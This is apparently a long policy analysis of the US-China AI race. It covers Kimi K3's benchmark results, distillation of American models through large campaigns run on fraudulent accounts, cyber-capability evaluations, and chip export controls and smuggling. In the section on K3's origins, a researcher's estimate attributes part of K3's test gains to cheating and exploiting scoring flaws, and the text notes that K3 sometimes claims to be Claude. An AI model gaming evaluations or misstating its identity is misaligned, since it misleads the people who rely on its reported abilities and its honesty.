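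Moonshot's K3 took first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard. On the Artificial Analysis index it fell between Fable 5, then 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, which is a gap of about a month and a half. But scaling01 points out that 58 per cent of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. Moonshot also published results on 35 tests it chose itself. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, and the tests included no hacking and little serious mathematics.

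K3 did much worse on tests that Moonshot had left out. According to The Decoder, it scored about 39 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90 per cent.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with an average of 76 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The most serious result an attacker can achieve is to run any code they like on the target's computer, which the American models managed for an average of 20 flaws and K3 for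 none.

K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary. Still, K3 broke into a weakly protected network on its own, and anyone would soon be able to download it, which matters more to a small company with poor security than how far K3 was behind Fable 5.

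Other observers were less impressed than the headline writers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, called K3 a true frontier model but put the gap at three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that K3's unofficial Epoch score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He thought K3 did better on tests than it would in practice, and was roughly as capable as one should have expected for its size.

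K3 also had less of a price advantage than earlier Chinese models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and far above DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.04. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5 on a test of office work. Test scores don't reflect this kind of inefficiency, but it matters to a country short of chips.

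### The autumn models

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open model had ever come so close to the top. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported allegations about paid influencers. The allegations are a reason to discount enthusiasm on social media, but they don't affect an independent firm's test scores.

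A harder coding test gave a different result. The 60 tasks in the "sudo L7" test, on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, require a senior engineer's judgement, for example to spot hidden risks or to notice that technically correct code is the wrong thing to release. K3.1 Pro, which was 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on another measure, scored 16.7 per cent, little more than half of GPT-6 Astra's 31.1 per cent. Opus 5.5 scored 45.6 per cent.

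Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, however, each scored only 16.1 per cent, slightly below K3.1 Pro. On this test, the American lead comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two slowed down, America's position would depend on whether Google or Meta could replace them.

By early December, American developers had widened their lead again on the index where Kimi had looked close. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, compared with 3 points in October. The article also cited a different index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier American model.

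### Whether the gap is growing

Measured as a percentage, the American lead has been shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Bloomberg's figures also show the gap narrowing. These percentages have the same problem as Stanford's, and they tend to shrink anyway as models approach full marks.

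Open models were six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by July 2026. AISI warns that the gap may not stay this narrow, because no open model it had tested by then had matched the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In CAISI's trend lines, the best American models stay roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones up to the spring, with no sign of the gap narrowing.

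The American lead on the Epoch index was over eight months at the end of 2025. It had fallen to about five months when K3 came out, if scaling01's preliminary score for K3 is right. Part of that drop comes from measuring on launch day, when the gap usually looks smaller. Using trend lines fitted through each country's best models, the gap was about six months in July, and scaling01 found no date at which the Chinese line would cross the American one. The average gap for open-weight models grew slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

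The gap between American and Chinese models has changed direction fastest on the Artificial Analysis index, where it almost vanished in October and was wide again by December. In July, scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the index's past scores, which showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. In November, Ahmed instead forecast an American lead of up to nine months, though a single model release could prove either forecast wrong.

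All current backward-looking estimates of the American lead are shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028. The lead was that large on the Epoch index in the spring of 2024, shortly before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

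## How AI capabilities spread from the leader to others

China has usually been less than a year behind the United States despite having much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can stay close on a smaller budget partly because it doesn't have to discover everything for itself. If most of China's progress comes from learning what American developers have already worked out, the United States will struggle to extend its lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

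### Papers, people and new ideas

Rivals can use a published method without having to discover it themselves, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough for them to reproduce it. OpenAI explained little about o1, the first reasoning model, but several other laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

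These cases show that copying can be quick, but they don't measure how much it has helped China. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a laboratory that understood a new American method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy what others have found.

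American developers also adopt ideas from China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising a design that activates only the most relevant parts of a large model. Leading developers everywhere now use this design.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. So far this has probably helped the United States more than China. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China still has many researchers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41 per cent worked in China and 34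 per cent in the United States. These figures don't show what the researchers learned from previous employers.

A follower can also make its own discoveries, and would have to do so to overtake the leader. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that being unable to add more chips "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot says Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2.

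Many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to innovate faster. That is probably right on average, although a single breakthrough in China that required little compute could break the pattern.

### Downloadable weights

Releasing a model's weights spreads a capability more completely than publishing a paper, because the recipient gets a working model. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

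Publishing model weights does little to bring the best American capabilities to China, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed, but it greatly helps spread Chinese capabilities to everyone else. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Luong. The evidence of this spread is unusually good because the models are public, though a company can use one without disclosing it.

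### What distillation can do

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probability its teacher gives each possible next word. American companies don't reveal those probabilities to customers, so their rivals have to use cruder methods. They can train a student on the teacher's answers, or ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and keep the best ones. Nathan Lambert calls this "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and considers it arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day.

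DeepSeek's models show how well distillation can work. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, solved 72.6 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5 per cent and a 1.5-billion-parameter version only 28.9 per cent, so a model can be too small to gain most of R1's ability this way. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a laboratory's compute several times as effective, and more so for narrow skills. That would make up for much of a tenfold compute shortage, but not all of it.

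Training a student model on a teacher model's answers has other limits. Adding those answers sometimes makes the student worse, and researchers have to work out why in each case. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

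Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words) in this way. Olmo 3, an American open model he had worked on, used 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training. He thought the data could meaningfully improve a model, but he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' success.

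The numbers have grown enormously since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Because the observation periods differ, the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
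| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure Lambert had dismissed, so his judgement that DeepSeek barely used Claude is out of date. His technical doubts about distillation still apply.

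OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February it told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It named no company. It acknowledged that the copies don't match the originals' full performance, but said they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

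The warnings did not stop the practice. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's operators had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table", along with the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that Americans need a licence to supply (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and said that firms in China had been targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

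China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba did not respond to Global Times's request for comment before the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". A Fudan University centre in Shanghai likewise treats the White House memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

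Tian is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of false accounts. The agencies' advisory adds some support to Anthropic's account, though it may be based partly on information from the companies. It seems very likely that Chinese laboratories distilled American models on a large scale. It is much harder to say how much this helped them, because the number of exchanges measures only their effort.

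ByteDance offers a rough comparison, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance remains one of China's leading developers, so distillation can't be essential, though Zhang evidently expected it to help.

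### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, tried to quantify this after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. His percentages, which Mowshowitz reproduces, are one researcher's guess at why K3's gains on tests were so large, not at where all of its abilities came from.

| Source of K3's outsized gains on tests | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at the tests | 25% |
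| Tuning for common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in how tests award points | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real improvement that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| New ideas that Western frontier models didn't already have | 10% |

Of the 15 points guessed for distillation, only 3 come from imitating Claude's answers. The other 12 come from using frontier models as judges, either to grade training data that Moonshot made itself or to pick the best of many attempts. If the top three rows reflect little real ability, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or about 43 per cent. Distillation can therefore look minor or very important, depending on whether those rows are counted.

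Most observers who have used K3 think distillation helped but falls well short of explaining its performance. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, says distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot, doesn't think it can explain away K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance only by learning from American ones. Mowshowitz is more confident that distillation mattered, and points out that K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, which one user saw about one time in ten.

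K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Claude refuses many hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few good answers to copy. But Moonshot might also have left hacking out of the training data, or K3 might be worse at difficult reasoning.

### American models as research assistants

Chinese laboratories can also use an American model to speed up their own research, without training on its answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure, study new model designs and develop the simulated tasks its models train on.

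There is no good estimate of how much time this saved. The savings could be large, judging by how heavily OpenAI relies on its own agents. As AI takes over more research, a Chinese laboratory with access to an American model could gain more by using it for research than by training on its answers. American developers would still have some advantage, because they can use models they haven't released and run far more copies.

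### Theft

A thief who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, rather than the imperfect copy that distillation produces, and could close a gap of many months in a day. Stolen research secrets would take longer to use but might help with every later model.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that American companies cannot keep a determined state out of their systems. If so, China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The evidence is mainly of weak defences, not known thefts. Anthropic's accusations concern what Claude wrote to its users, not stolen weights. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace and a victim might keep quiet.

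### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies learn from Chinese models too, and some build products on them. The coding tool company Cursor based its Composer 2 agent on Kimi K2.5 and then trained it further, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Kimi for some of its lower-level work.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. Cursor, for example, ran Moonshot's Kimi through an American hosting company.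 A hidden flaw in the weights is harder to rule out. A company that builds its products on Kimi also depends on Moonshot to keep releasing new versions.

Cheap open models might also slow the leader down. Ball argues that they discourage investment in frontier AI, because customers who can get a model that is almost as good elsewhere will pay less for the best one. K3's higher price makes this less of a worry than it was with earlier Chinese models.

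Chinese laboratories may stop releasing the weights of their best models. In May, Anthropic wrote that they seemed to be moving away from open releases, and Alibaba had shown signs of doing so. By July, however, Alibaba was returning to open weights. Mowshowitz thinks its closed models weren't good enough to compete with American ones. Moonshot also promised K3's weights within days of announcing the model. This suggests that Chinese laboratories release weights partly because they are behind, and one that took the lead would have much more to gain from charging for access.

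### Using AI in the wider economy

Beijing's August 2025 "AI+" programme sets targets for using AI in science, industry, government and public services. It aims for 90 per cent adoption by 2030.

Luong argues that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other. A factory installs a cheap open model to inspect parts or guide robots. The work produces data that American laboratories cannot find on the internet. Developers use this data to improve the next model, which more factories then install. Beijing encourages this by letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets and by subsidising access to models. Some provinces have offered to halve data centres' electricity bills.

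The argument is plausible for robots and industrial software but less convincing for general-purpose models, since millions of hours of welding data may not help a model prove theorems or write code. It is also unclear whether Chinese factories will share their data with developers, and Jeffrey Ding doubts that China is especially good at spreading new technology.

The available figures don't show which country uses AI more. In January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 for the same score on one index, which should encourage adoption. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, but most people who use Claude don't go through it. Anthropic says businesses still use closed models more than Chinese open ones. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025. China's main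 cloud providers invested less than $40 billion by one estimate, and the country as a whole invested $98 billion by another. This money pays for training as well as serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to adoption.

### Would slowing down slow both countries?

If Chinese labs gain much of their capability by training on the outputs of American models, American progress speeds up Chinese progress too, because each better version of Claude or GPT provides better training data. An American slowdown might therefore also slow China, which would weaken the objection that a pause would simply give China the lead.

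Gan's model uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that China would need about a year to close a six-month gap if the United States stopped. On the Epoch index, a six-month lead is about 7 points at the usual American pace. If China took 12 months to cover those 7 points, it would be advancing at half that pace. In *America First*, mtslive argues on similar grounds that the United States could slow AI down without a treaty, but admits that this is speculation with little empirical support.

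An American slowdown would work this way only if Chinese laboratories depended on new American models, not just existing ones. They could keep learning from the best model already on sale until they matched it, so they might slow down only as the gap closed. They would also have to lack the chips and ideas to continue alone. Every leading American company would have to slow down too, because if only Anthropic did, Chinese laboratories could distil OpenAI's models instead.

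The argument also assumes that American advances spread to rivals. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never released to the public. An American company could in principle race ahead of its rivals in private and reveal very little to them, if it kept out spies and could do without the revenue from its best model. That would protect the lead, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the company built something dangerous.

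Better defences against distillation would also reduce how much an American slowdown holds China back. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts and distillation was important to Chinese progress, that progress should slow noticeably over the next year. The American lead had widened by December, which is consistent with this prediction, but a simpler explanation is that American companies had just released better models.

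Anthropic wants to block the channels through which AI capabilities spread while American developers keep advancing. It argues that tighter limits on chips would help, because distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is close to impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models. AI Futures Project suggests slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible. If American laboratories are as easy to steal from as the group believes, this approach could leave the United States with a larger lead in superhuman AI than racing would.

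## What export controls have done

The US government has tried to keep advanced AI out of China mainly by limiting China's supply of chips. After four years of controls, Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are only about half a year behind. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are really about AI, not semiconductors. By that standard, a chip shortage in China counts as a success only if it has held back Chinese AI.

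### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and officials normally refused to grant them. The rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a chip that was still powerful but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government stopped considering exchange speed, which ended H800 sales, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

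ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the October 2023 and December 2024 rules as expansions of the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in the December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

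In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips without a licence, and most other countries could buy limited amounts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

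Policy on selling chips to China itself changed direction even faster. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would consider each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American users, exporters had to certify that they were not delaying American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

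Few chips arrived despite this apparently major loosening. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China and received permission for 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links. In July a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" had shipped. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200, and by November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chip.

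While the controls were in force, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, explains that American rules governed goods crossing borders. A Malaysian company could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet, unless, for instance, the customer was under sanctions or hid behind a shell company. People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese developers trained their models abroad and ran them on weaker chips at home. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but would almost certainly not get one for its own data centre in Malaysia, even though it could rent better chips there from another company.

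Kimi K3 drew attention to Chinese companies' use of chips overseas. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training models on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand to get round the controls. By August the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau treat renting like a physical export, but the bill was not yet law in early December.

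The administration then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual for a Commerce Department rule and suggests that other departments did not trust Commerce to act alone.

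The new rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster describes it, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is enough to serve customers on a small scale but far from enough to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a big training job between them.

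Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories. One remaining gap is that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

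### Why chipmaking is the bottleneck

China has good chip designers and plenty of electricity, but it struggles to manufacture AI chips. Machines print each AI processor onto a silicon wafer as billions of tiny switches, layer by layer. The factory then cuts up the wafer, discards the processors that don't work and packages the rest with high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features, and export controls bar it from selling them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that need several passes to print the finest layers, which takes longer and ruins more processors.

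Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) shows how far behind export controls leave China. SMIC and Huawei can make processors of the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers are newer). TSMC's capacity for newer generations is over 11 times as large. China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027 if few of the processors worked and a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity went to AI. If half the processors worked and half the capacity went to AI, it could make enough for more than 6 million.

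Even 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips would not bring China level with the US. David Feith, who favours the controls, calculates from public data that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. On that basis, 6 million Ascends would match 750,000 to 1.2 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025 and has been expanding since.

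A shortage of memory may prevent Huawei from finishing that many chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make about 85 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Micron of the United States makes the rest. China's CXMT planned to begin mass production of a recent type in 2026 but had not yet shown that it could. Epoch AI estimates that, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, in line with the figure Anthropic cites. With Chinese memory alone, it could stay at about 1 per cent until 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind.

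More electricity would not solve China's chip shortage. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough spare power in 2030 to run 280 gigawatts of data centres. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much power as American ones for the same work, so 280 gigawatts of Chinese chips would do only as much as about 110 gigawatts of American chips. That would still be enough to match American compute if China could make the chips.

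Chinese factories also depend on foreign companies to maintain the machines they already have. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in China or supplying spare parts. Without service and parts, the machines would eventually fail. This could hurt China more than another limit on finished chips, because it would reduce what China can make for itself.

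### How many chips got through

Analysts measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented compute, and estimated that China has about 2.7 million. Another ChinaTalk author estimated 2.8 million from how much compute Chinese AI services seem to need. The two did not share their numbers until they had finished, though the second author acknowledges that they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

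Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The low end is based on indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000. Higher estimates depend on a judgement about how much smuggling goes undetected.

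One American prosecution concerns $2.5 billion of servers, in what Fortune called a "China smuggling scandal". If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, that would buy roughly 50,000 chips. The criminal case is huge, but 50,000 chips is a small part of Epoch AI's median estimate. The chip figure is also based on the alleged value of the servers, not on a count of chips found in China.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's figure is nearly a year more recent. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the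 United States. The restricted chips would use only about 6 per cent of China's capacity, but much of that capacity is used for ordinary computing, so their share of China's AI compute would be far higher.

Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is mainly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal, so SemiAnalysis uses prices to identify likely AI servers. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which is plausible for AI servers but far too high for most others. SemiAnalysis finds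 at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026.

The prices are good evidence that AI servers are reaching China by this route, but they cannot show which shipments broke the law or how many chips each contained. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its larger estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a smaller discrepancy in earlier figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

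The amount of rented compute is even less certain, because cloud companies do not publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, or from about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for China to more than three times that total. The high figure mainly reflects uncertainty. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the new rule.

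The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, brought the problem to public attention in November. American officials had been investigating whether it supplied American compute to Chinese customers. According to reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, though the timing does not prove that the contact caused the pause. The department also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the list.

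Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned at the board's request during the affair but was back in the job by early December, when senators questioned him, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that by then Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks had put loans for related data centres on hold. At least while they fear prosecution, suppliers may do more to stop smuggling than the rules themselves do.

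### What would have happened without them

The effect of the controls cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it could have bought as many chips as it liked. But the gap in compute is large. American cloud companies have about 16 million H100-equivalents, nearly six times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. According to Rhodium Group, American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

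Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 per cent of America's, even after it doubles to an expected $139 billion in 2026. But Chinese companies might spend less because they cannot buy the chips they want, so low spending does not show that the controls are irrelevant.

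Companies applied for licences to send 3.4 million chips to China in six months. These would have more than doubled the country's compute, so there was clearly a lot of unmet demand. At around $30,000 each, however, they would have cost about $100 billion, most of China's expected AI investment for the whole year. Applicants probably asked for more than they could have paid for, perhaps because they expected officials to cut the numbers. The controls have almost certainly left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought, though not 3.4 million chips less.

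Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power is holding their companies back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly one of compute. He said the largest American models use 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers are stuck at tens of billions and "far from being able to train" models that large. He also blamed the shortage for China's gaps in applications and talent, because researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments. Executives at Alibaba and Z.ai gave similar explanations earlier that year.

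These companies' statements are good evidence that compute matters, because the companies know better than anyone what limits their work and have little reason to flatter American policy. A founder talking to investors does have a reason to blame a chip shortage instead of his own decisions, and to suggest that money would fix the problem. The statements are weaker evidence about the controls, since a company can be short of chips because it is short of money.

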